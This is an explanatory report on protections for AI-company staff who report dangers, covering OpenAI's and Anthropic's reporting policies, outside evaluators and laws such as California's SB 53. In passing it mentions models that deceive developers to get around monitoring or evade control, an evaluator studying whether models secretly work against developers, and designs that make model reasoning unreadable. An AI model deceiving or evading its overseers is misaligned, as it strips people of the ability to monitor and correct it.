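Fear of retaliation is a standard explanation for silence, and IZA World of Labor lists it alongside moral reluctance in a review of internal whistleblowing. A company that tried to check whether the fear is justified by asking people who reported a problem whether they had suffered for it would get a misleading answer if the people in most danger had kept quiet.

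Suppose 100 employees see a problem. Sixty report it, and managers punish six of them, so the measured retaliation rate is 10%. The other 40 stay silent because they have vindictive managers, who would have punished half of them. If all 100 had reported the problem, managers would have punished 26% of them, more than twice the measured rate.

The measured rate could also be too high. Someone who missed a promotion after making a report may blame the report when the real reason was the quality of her work. A company could compare the promotions, pay and departures of people who reported with those of similar colleagues who did not, though this would still miss people who never dared to report.

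### When records and rules might help people speak

A record can protect the person who made a report. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see a hotline as a liability because it creates "a digital paper trail" that a court could demand. The same trail, like a dated Slack message, could also help an employee, for instance by showing that her poor performance review came only after her warning. Some employees might therefore speak more readily in a channel that keeps messages, although the hotline study did not test this.

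Monitoring might also make employees more willing to voice doubts if it stops the harassment they expect in response. The evidence on this is indirect. Festic and colleagues cite a study of more than seven million comments on ten German Facebook pages, before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. Deletions rose slightly for two months, but the number and tone of comments showed no further sign of self-censorship. The study doesn't show that targets of abuse began to speak more freely.

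In one experiment, 540 Americans saw a website feature connected with either surveillance or content moderation. Both features caused negative feelings, but only surveillance made people hold back. Staff may therefore accept a rule against abuse more easily than general scanning of their messages. That difference could disappear if the company enforces the rule by scanning everything, since it could use the same software to search for critics.

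### How far this applies to AI researchers

Rivals would quickly hire many highly paid researchers, so these researchers have less reason to fear dismissal than most people in these studies. But they may also have more money at stake, especially if they would lose shares by leaving. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a reputation for leaking could also follow a researcher from one to another. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and the answer probably differs between a famous scientist and a new hire.

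Money can also keep people quiet without any threat. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) considered why AI staff might hide problems from outside reviewers. They cite an experiment in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the rewards, and suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. They also mention fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, and worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. Their evidence comes from other settings, so it shows these motives are plausible at AI companies but not how common they are.

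Korbak's report that former colleagues at OpenAI were now afraid to talk to outsiders is consistent with a chilling effect, but nobody measured how freely they had talked before. The next time a frontier developer changes its monitoring, it could collect better evidence by introducing the change in randomly chosen teams a few months before the others. An outside researcher could then compare how often each group raised problems that an audit later confirmed. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because staff in the teams without the new monitoring would hear about it and might become more careful too.

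## How well do the companies' own reporting routes work?

Under their written policies, OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff report a danger, anonymously if they wish. It is hard to tell how well this works in practice, because no frontier developer regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what it does about them. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by January 2026. Since then, outside evaluators have started working inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff could also take concerns to these evaluators, but OpenAI restricts which employees may talk to them.

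### The published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its reporting policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that this was a few months after the row over the company's restrictive agreements with staff.

Under the original three-page policy (OpenAI, 2024), staff had a responsibility to report suspected misconduct. In January, OpenAI (2026) adopted a 13-page version that adds a separate process for "AI safety concerns", meaning good-faith concerns that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

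Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published at the time.

The Anthropic column below follows AIWI's summary, except for the last row. That row comes from Anthropic's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, as reported in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

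| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| What counts | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymity | Yes, through an "Integrity Line" that lets Compliance reply without learning who wrote | Yes, through a tool from NAVEX |
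| Who looks into it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team for misconduct. Compliance and subject experts for safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Access to the board | Compliance may take a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Staff have no direct route | AIWI mentions none |
| Deadlines | For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report in 2 business days and give an update within 30 days. None for safety concerns | AIWI mentions none |
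| Protection from retaliation | OpenAI bans retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith | Anthropic regards these reports as legally protected, though AIWI was unsure on what basis |
| Freedom to go outside | Staff may go to regulators, police or Congress without telling OpenAI. They have no general protection for going to the press | Anthropic said its policy protects external reporting |

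OpenAI's policy covers far more than Anthropic's. An Anthropic employee who sees a danger that the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention has to rely on rules that outsiders can't read. When Anthropic published its policy, Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, was the officer who received reports. He presumably understood the technical questions better than a compliance team would, but he had a large stake in the company's success.

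Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has promised to check through internal and external reviews whether it follows its reporting policy. AIWI says no other frontier developer had publicly committed to this, although AIWI did not know what Anthropic would measure.

Some of OpenAI's rules could also make staff wary. Its list of misconduct includes "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels", so colleagues could report a researcher for discussing a danger on Signal. Global Security Investigations, one of the teams that takes misconduct reports, questioned the three safety researchers before OpenAI dismissed them. An employee who distrusts that team can go to Compliance instead.

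### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Much less is public about the other companies. In the summer of 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a private policy. When asked why, the company said the policy applied only to its employees. This is a weak reason, because people considering a job there might want to know how the company treats staff who report a danger.

Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for companies to publish their policies. He did not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

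Like most large listed companies, Google, Meta and Microsoft have general codes of conduct and ethics hotlines. These are better suited to reports of fraud or harassment than to concerns about a model when no rule has been broken. At Microsoft, the 2025 email filter reportedly also delayed messages to human resources, so even a general route can fail for reasons unrelated to its design.

An unpublished policy could be as good as OpenAI's. AIWI thinks this is unlikely, but nobody outside the company can check. The Future of Life Institute points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists publishing the policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

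### Following one report through OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed, so it is the easiest one to test against an example. The researcher whose team skipped a safety test would go through roughly these steps:

1. She raises the missing test with her team. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns through normal business channels first, because judging them takes a lot of context.
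2. If this doesn't work, she takes the concern to Compliance, either by name or through the Integrity Line.
3. Someone decides whether she is reporting misconduct or an AI safety concern.
4. If it is a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people made the decision and had enough information.
5. If they did, Compliance can close the matter. Otherwise it may go to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board committee.
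6. Compliance tells her that the review is over.

The first step can undermine her anonymity in the second. OpenAI says it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anyone, but if she has already argued for the test on Slack, her colleagues will easily guess who wrote the anonymous report. An employee who expects to need anonymity may therefore do better to skip the first step, even though OpenAI recommends it.

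The choice in step 3 matters because only misconduct gets a formal investigation and deadlines. Intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies are misconduct. But the policy lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. The skipped test could be either, depending on whether the team skipped it on purpose. She may not know whether it did, and it might take an investigation to find out.

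In step 4, the reviewers mainly ask how the decision was made. If senior people knew about the missing test and chose to release the model anyway, the reviewers could conclude that the process had worked. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a compliance team is poorly placed to overrule experts on a technical judgement. But the researcher may have gone to Compliance because she thought those experts had made a bad decision.

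It is also unclear whether the subject experts come from inside or outside the company, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). If they are insiders, they may work closely with the people whose decision they are reviewing.

Even if everyone acts in good faith, Compliance may finish reviewing a concern too late, because OpenAI doesn't promise to delay a release in the meantime. If the model is due out in two weeks, it could be in public use before the employee who raised the concern hears anything, and even a 30-day deadline would not have helped her much.

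If she disagrees with the outcome, the policy gives her no appeal and no way to take the concern to the board committee herself. She can still go to a government body, such as the California attorney general's hotline. Her legal protection would then depend on where she works and what she reports.

### How outside groups have judged the routes

AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy, with input from legal and governance scholars, against Transparency International's principles for internal reporting systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the 2024 version. It found that the 2026 version at least partly followed eight of them, including three of the five it had called critical. OpenAI says it was already revising the policy when it received AIWI's comments, so the comments may not have caused the changes.

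The remaining gaps include no appeal, unclear independence from Legal and senior management, and no published figures on use. AIWI gave OpenAI credit for its new deadlines, although the policy sets them only for misconduct. AIWI assessed the policy as written, and a company's actual practice can be better or worse.

AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally. It cites figures from US securities cases, in which about 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, but 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures applied to the same 100 whistleblowers and 20 of them suffered retaliation, those 20 would include 19 of the 75 who reported internally first and one of the other 25. Those who reported internally first would then have faced about six times the risk of retaliation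 (25% against 4%).

The two figures cover different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. Some gap is still likely, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. This gives a cautious employee a reason to go to a regulator first, even though the company could often fix the problem faster.

The Future of Life Institute's index relies on public records and companies' survey answers. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes answers from five companies, one of which, the Chinese developer Z.ai, declined to answer questions about whistleblowing. The answers show what companies say they offer, but employees did not check them.

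The institute also lists publicly known whistleblower and retaliation cases. In late 2025 it had found no new ones at OpenAI or Anthropic since the summer. It listed one at Google, unrelated to AI safety, in which a former Google Cloud director alleged retaliation for reporting his supervisor's misconduct. It found no cases at DeepSeek or Z.ai, but that may only mean that their staff rarely talk to the press.

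AIWI's set of 30 anonymous cases is even harder to interpret. The group calls the cases "selected" but doesn't say how it chose them, so they aren't evidence of how common such disclosures are. AIWI describes 16 of them in detail, presumably the ones it counts as safety cases. These include delays to a data-centre project and the departure of half of xAI's founders, which are not really safety warnings. In some cases the sources were government officials rather than company staff.

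A few of the cases suggest that internal warnings failed. Former employees told the Washington Post that safety teams at X and xAI had repeatedly warned managers that their AI tools could produce sexual images of children. After Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it. The publicity led to a change that Meta had not made by itself, though it is unclear whether the source had first complained internally.

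James Ball, who wrote the Transformer article and has worked with many whistleblowers, says almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before they came to the press. This is a good reason to take the failures seriously, but he would rarely meet people whose internal reports had succeeded, since they wouldn't need a journalist.

### Outside evaluators as another route

Outside evaluators could be useful to an employee who distrusts Compliance but doesn't want to go to a regulator, because giving them information with the company's permission is not leaking. OpenAI's policy protects reports to public authorities, but an evaluator such as METR is not one, so what staff may tell it depends on its agreement with the company.

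Those agreements have often been restrictive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, for example, its researchers had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered worse than their own. According to Hindustan Times, Korbak says he warned colleagues at OpenAI that METR would not get enough access.

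In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, comes closer to this. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV, METR staff have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

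OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement over the summer, which The Straits Times describes in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the clearest on what happens to information from staff.

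| | OpenAI's summer pilot | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, for three weeks | Six METR employees | Six people, for four months |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Staff should share information, apart from some categories | Staff whom OpenAI selects |
| What they may publish | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Findings that Anthropic can't veto, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
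| Can they discuss the redactions? | Not independently | Yes, without revealing what Anthropic withheld | They can explain how redactions affect their conclusions |

Anthropic withholds model architectures, customer data and legally privileged information from METR. The company thinks architectures are especially likely to leak, and a rival could copy a new design. But the dispute at OpenAI began with designs that might make a model's reasoning unreadable. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could presumably tell METR that a model had become harder to monitor, but not explain the design that caused it.

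An OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo unless Apollo first involves the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports this rule and adds that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that the industry has no standards for this kind of work.

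If an approved employee tells Apollo that her team switched off a safety monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. This rule stops Apollo from publishing a false rumour as fact. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, which is better than silence. But if only three people knew about the monitor, asking OpenAI to confirm the claim could reveal that one of them had talked.

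Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. METR had made a similar point in October when it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Private interviews would help a nervous employee more than giving outsiders access to Slack, which would also let them read the messages of staff who never agreed to talk to them.

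The assessments are also limited in scope. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will first examine one large training run. According to thezvi, none of the four organisations is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A skipped test that an employee knows about might therefore be outside the evaluator's remit.

OpenAI and Anthropic also choose their evaluators, who may want to be invited back. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that an assessment is not truly independent if the company controls so much of it. The evaluators have still published criticism. In October, METR released its findings on weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. It has also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

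### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It calls for four layers of oversight, set out in Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

1. Technical and operational controls, including monitoring of models during training and use.
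2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
4. An independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator.

The fourth layer could help staff because it gives their concerns two routes to the board that bypass the executives who made the decision. But none of these layers gives an individual employee the right to approach the committee or the evaluator. The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or require a particular method of testing, so each company can decide how much its staff may say.

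OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Koch and his co-authors argue that a company that polices itself voluntarily shares what it wants and hides the rest. They wrote after OpenAI's dismissals, and Koch campaigns for stronger protection for insiders. But the weakness they describe is real, because employees can't ask a court to enforce the accord if their company breaks it.

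### Two older schemes in the US government

Two government agencies have given dissenters some of what OpenAI's policy lacks. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, an employee who disagrees with the agency on a technical question can file a "differing professional opinion". The agency normally sets up a three-person panel, with one member chosen from a list that the employee suggests. The panel writes a report, and a senior manager makes a decision. The employee can appeal the decision and can also ask the agency to publish the file.

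In 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process to argue that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. The NRC rejected his opinion in 2014, and again on appeal, and the plant kept running. But other specialists reviewed his opinion, and the public can read the NRC's written reasons for rejecting it.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, during the Vietnam War, lets diplomats send policy disagreements to the department's leaders. The policy planning staff must reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, and the rules forbid reprisals.

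The best-known messages sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel have rarely changed policy. In 2016, 51 officials used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, which President Obama did not order. In 2017, about 1,000 signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. Rules against reprisals may not reassure staff much after a remark like that. In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse. The secretary of state read their message and replied, but Kabul fell about a month after they sent it.

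The share of decisions that a scheme overturns is a poor measure of its value, because a dissenter can be wrong. A better measure may be whether someone with authority considered the argument and answered it. By that measure, an AI company could gain from copying the NRC's panel. If the researcher had suggested one of the reviewers, her concern about the missing test would be harder to dismiss without proper consideration. The company would need a much faster version, because Peck's case took more than a year including the appeal, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time.

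## When does the law protect an AI employee who reports a danger?

The law protects an AI employee most reliably when the danger she reports involves lawbreaking and she reports it to her employer or a public authority. Many dangers from AI involve no lawbreaking, so she can be unprotected even when her warning is accurate. California, New York and the European Union each protect some warnings about these lawful dangers. A bill that would protect many such warnings across the United States has been in the Senate since May 2025 without a vote.

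### Why a danger may not count

Suppose a safety engineer at a frontier developer finds that an unreleased model gives unusually good advice on making a virus more contagious. Her managers know but decide to release it anyway. No federal statute forbids the release, so if she writes to a federal agency, she is reporting a danger but not an offence.

Sayidali and colleagues explain that there is no single federal whistleblower law, and that the statutes covering private companies mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government. A government scientist who tests an AI model and reports a danger could therefore have more protection than an engineer who reports the same danger at the company that built it.

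Lawmakers have a reason to prefer protecting reports of lawbreaking over reports of danger. A judge can compare what a company did with what a rule required, but may struggle to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release when experts disagree. Still, federal law has protected government employees who report dangers for decades, which suggests that courts can manage this difficulty. The judge also only has to decide whether the employee had reasonable grounds to think the model was dangerous, not whether it was.

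A legislature can protect reports of danger directly, or it can make the dangerous conduct illegal so that a warning about it becomes a report of lawbreaking. California has done some of both.

### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out the state's protections for staff at frontier developers, which it defines as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The protections have been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

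The law's main protections are for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by a model that has escaped control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities should qualify, but a product manager who notices such a capability probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor.

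The engineer must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the company has broken the transparency rules in SB 53. The other is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

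- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The virus advice could meet this test. A chatbot that encouraged a thousand vulnerable users, one at a time, to harm themselves would not meet it, because no single incident would be large enough. To be protected, someone at OpenAI who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in would have needed reasonable grounds to fear an attack far larger than the theft of a set of puzzle answers.

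The employee protections are broader than the rest of the law in one respect. They cover dangers from any "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so they also cover dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models.

SB 53 also limits who may receive the report. The engineer can tell the California attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or California's Office of Emergency Services, although the same law requires that office to accept incident reports from the public.

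### How SB 53 turns a company's promises into law

Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the developer promises in its framework to test before each release whether the model can help with biological weapons, skipping the test breaks the law. An engineer can then report the skipped test without showing that anyone was in danger.

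This matters even more to her colleagues outside the safety team, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, intact. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of a law or regulation to a government agency or to someone at work with the authority to deal with it. A product manager who learns of the missing test can therefore report a breach of SB 53 under the older law, even though she is not a "covered employee" under SB 53.

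This protection is limited because each company writes its own framework. The company must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but it can do so in general terms, and an employee can't easily report a breach of a vague promise. The company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If the engineer's company never promised to run the test, she must still prove that she had reason to fear a catastrophe.

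### Anonymous reports and remedies under SB 53

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The standard for these reports is lower, since the employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any she has accused.

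These rules give a covered employee some things that OpenAI's written policy does not promise for safety concerns, including regular updates and a route to the board that doesn't depend on Compliance. They give her no right of appeal, and they don't delay the release.

If the company punishes the employee for her report, she can sue. Suppose it dismisses her two weeks after the report and blames missed deadlines. She has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her over the deadlines anyway. An employer with mixed motives would find this difficult.

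A court can also issue an order protecting her while the case continues. In deciding whether to issue one, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers. The fines of up to $1 million in SB 53 are for other failures, such as false statements or unreported incidents, and do not apply to retaliation.

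It is unclear how much this would help the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Balesni's internal warnings about unreadable models might count as protected reports if he reasonably believed such models created a catastrophic danger. But SB 53 does not protect reports to outside safety groups, and he and Korbak say those reports are what OpenAI objected to.

From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. These summaries may provide the first official numbers on how often AI staff report dangers. A low number would be hard to interpret, for the same reasons that a low number of reports to a company hotline is.

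### The late amendments and the trade-secret argument

SB 53's definition was broader in an earlier version. The California Legislature's analysis of that version described protection for "an employee" who reported a critical risk, with no condition about the employee's job. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had argued that experts who come forward about these models clearly needed stronger protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported for the San Francisco Public Press that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

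The criticism is strongest for people who come across a danger by accident. A data engineer may discover that someone deleted a dangerous test result, or a salesperson may learn that a customer has an unsafe version of a model. To be protected, both would have to report a violation of law, while a safety engineer could report the danger itself. An employee also may not know whether she is "responsible" for managing a risk, as the definition requires, until a court decides.

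Defenders of a narrow definition can reply that broad protection would put trade secrets at risk. If any employee who fears a catastrophe can send documents to the authorities, more people will do so, and some will include model designs or security details unnecessarily. Safety staff are better placed to judge what is relevant.

Limiting protection to safety staff does little to protect the most sensitive secrets, because safety staff often know them. The limits on who may receive a report protect secrets more directly. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law and requires the attorney general to strongly consider trade-secret and security risks before passing one on. California could have let every employee report to the same short list of recipients without letting any employee publish a model's design.

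Federal trade-secret law also has an exception for whistleblowers. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, people, including contractors, can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like most whistleblower protections, the exception doesn't cover a person who reports a lawful danger.

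### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it appears not to include whistleblower protections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists such protections only in the California and Illinois laws. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* groups the three laws together as if they all protected whistleblowers, but it compares them less closely.

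New York staff may have better protection than Californians. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to all industries, protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" as well as reports of lawbreaking. It covers former employees and independent contractors who have no employees of their own. The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths, and the person reporting it doesn't need to work on safety.

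A New York worker normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. She is exempt if, for instance, she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious or that her supervisor already knows and won't act. The engineer in the virus example could probably use the second exception, since her managers knew what the model could do.

Illinois's AI law, SB 315, includes protections for staff. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it resembles SB 53 in requiring frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report internally. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger since January 2025. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among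 states that otherwise protect only reports of legal violations, but Illinois is now an exception too.

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so these two states' laws will mostly help people who work remotely or in branch offices. A remote worker and their employer may disagree about which state's law applies.

### The European Union

EU protection also depends on lawbreaking, but the EU has made more of the relevant conduct illegal. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A European employee who reports that her company released such a model without evaluating it is therefore reporting a likely infringement, whatever her job and whether or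 not the company had promised to evaluate it.

The dates are easy to confuse:

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2021 | Deadline for EU countries to put the Whistleblower Directive into national law. Several were late |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 24 November 2025 | The AI Office's online tool for whistleblowers |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 87, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |

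The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its reporting tool accepts reports in any official EU language and lets the Office's staff exchange messages with people who stay anonymous. In the eight months before Article 87 applied, people who used the tool could rely on its confidentiality, but they were protected from retaliation only if the problem also fell under another area of law covered by the directive, such as product safety or data protection. The Commission's 2025 proposal to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems did not change the date for Article 87.

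The directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who help someone make a report. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. They can report to an authority without telling their employer first. The definition of a breach includes conduct that complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose, so someone could be protected for reporting that a company ran a meaningless evaluation to satisfy the Act.

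It also protects some disclosures to the press, which SB 53 never does. A person can usually go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not acted within three months, or six in some cases. She can do so immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with the problem. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that the harm had another cause.

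This protection works through the national law of EU countries. A European employee of an American company can use it, but an engineer in San Francisco who sends a report to the AI Office probably can't use it to challenge her dismissal in California. The AI Office might still act on her report.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who report that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. They must reasonably believe that reporting it is in the public interest. Reports to the employer qualify for protection most easily, and the conditions for going to the press are much stricter.

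### What changes when a company sells shares

An employee can sometimes report a safety concern to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a matter that affects investors. The SEC forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting it about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's staff agreements relied on this rule. The rule applies to private companies, and in 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

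The employee's concern has to involve securities law, though. If a company tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then releases one untested, it may have misled them. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes charges that the SEC settled with two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI. But those firms had lied about having a technology, and a missing safety test would be a harder case.

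Whistleblowers who help the SEC win more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10–30% of the money. The Dodd-Frank Act also entitles them to double back pay if their employer retaliates. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an engineer who tells only her manager that investors have been misled can't use it.

At a listed company, she could use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act instead. Congress passed it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Section 806 bars these companies from retaliating against an employee who reports suspected shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or a violation of SEC rules. The law protects reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

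Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so section 806 now protects its staff as it already protected those at Google, Microsoft and Meta. An Anthropic employee who tells her manager she believes the company has misled shareholders about its safety work now has a federal claim if the company punishes her for it. She must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, a deadline that someone looking for a new job could easily miss. She can win her job back, lost pay and compensation for other losses. The company can't use an agreement signed in advance to force her claim into private arbitration.

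The Supreme Court decided in 2014 that section 806 also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. An outside firm's employee who tests Anthropic's models may therefore be protected. It is less clear whether a self-employed tester would be.

A listed company must also set up a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting and auditing, overseen by the board's audit committee. The committee doesn't have to accept complaints about dangerous models. An engineer could perhaps use the channel by arguing that the company had misstated a safety risk in its accounts, but this would be an awkward way to report that a model helps people make viruses.

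Going public may make an honest company say less about safety. Its lawyers will want to avoid promises that could mislead investors if a team breaks them, and the engineer has little to report if the prospectus says only that testing "may" be incomplete. If a company sells models to the government and falsely certifies that it has tested them, the False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

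### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, led by Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would bring the danger standard for government employees to the AI industry. Under The Legal 500's summary, protected reports would cover three kinds of problem:

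- violations of federal law in the development or use of AI
- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- security weaknesses that could let a foreign entity or a thief obtain AI technology

The virus engineer would have a good claim under the bill, because her managers knew of a danger and did nothing. Someone like Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned OpenAI's board about weak security, would too. Neither would have to show that more than 50 people might die in one incident.

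According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, under the bill a worker could take the warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her boss, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliated. She would have six years to bring a claim, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. Sayidali and colleagues note that the bill would also bar agreements, made before a dispute arises, to send it to arbitration. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no financial reward for reporting.

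The bill's treatment of contractors is less clear. The Legal 500 says the bill covers them, while Sayidali and colleagues present covering contractors as an improvement made by a later version. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

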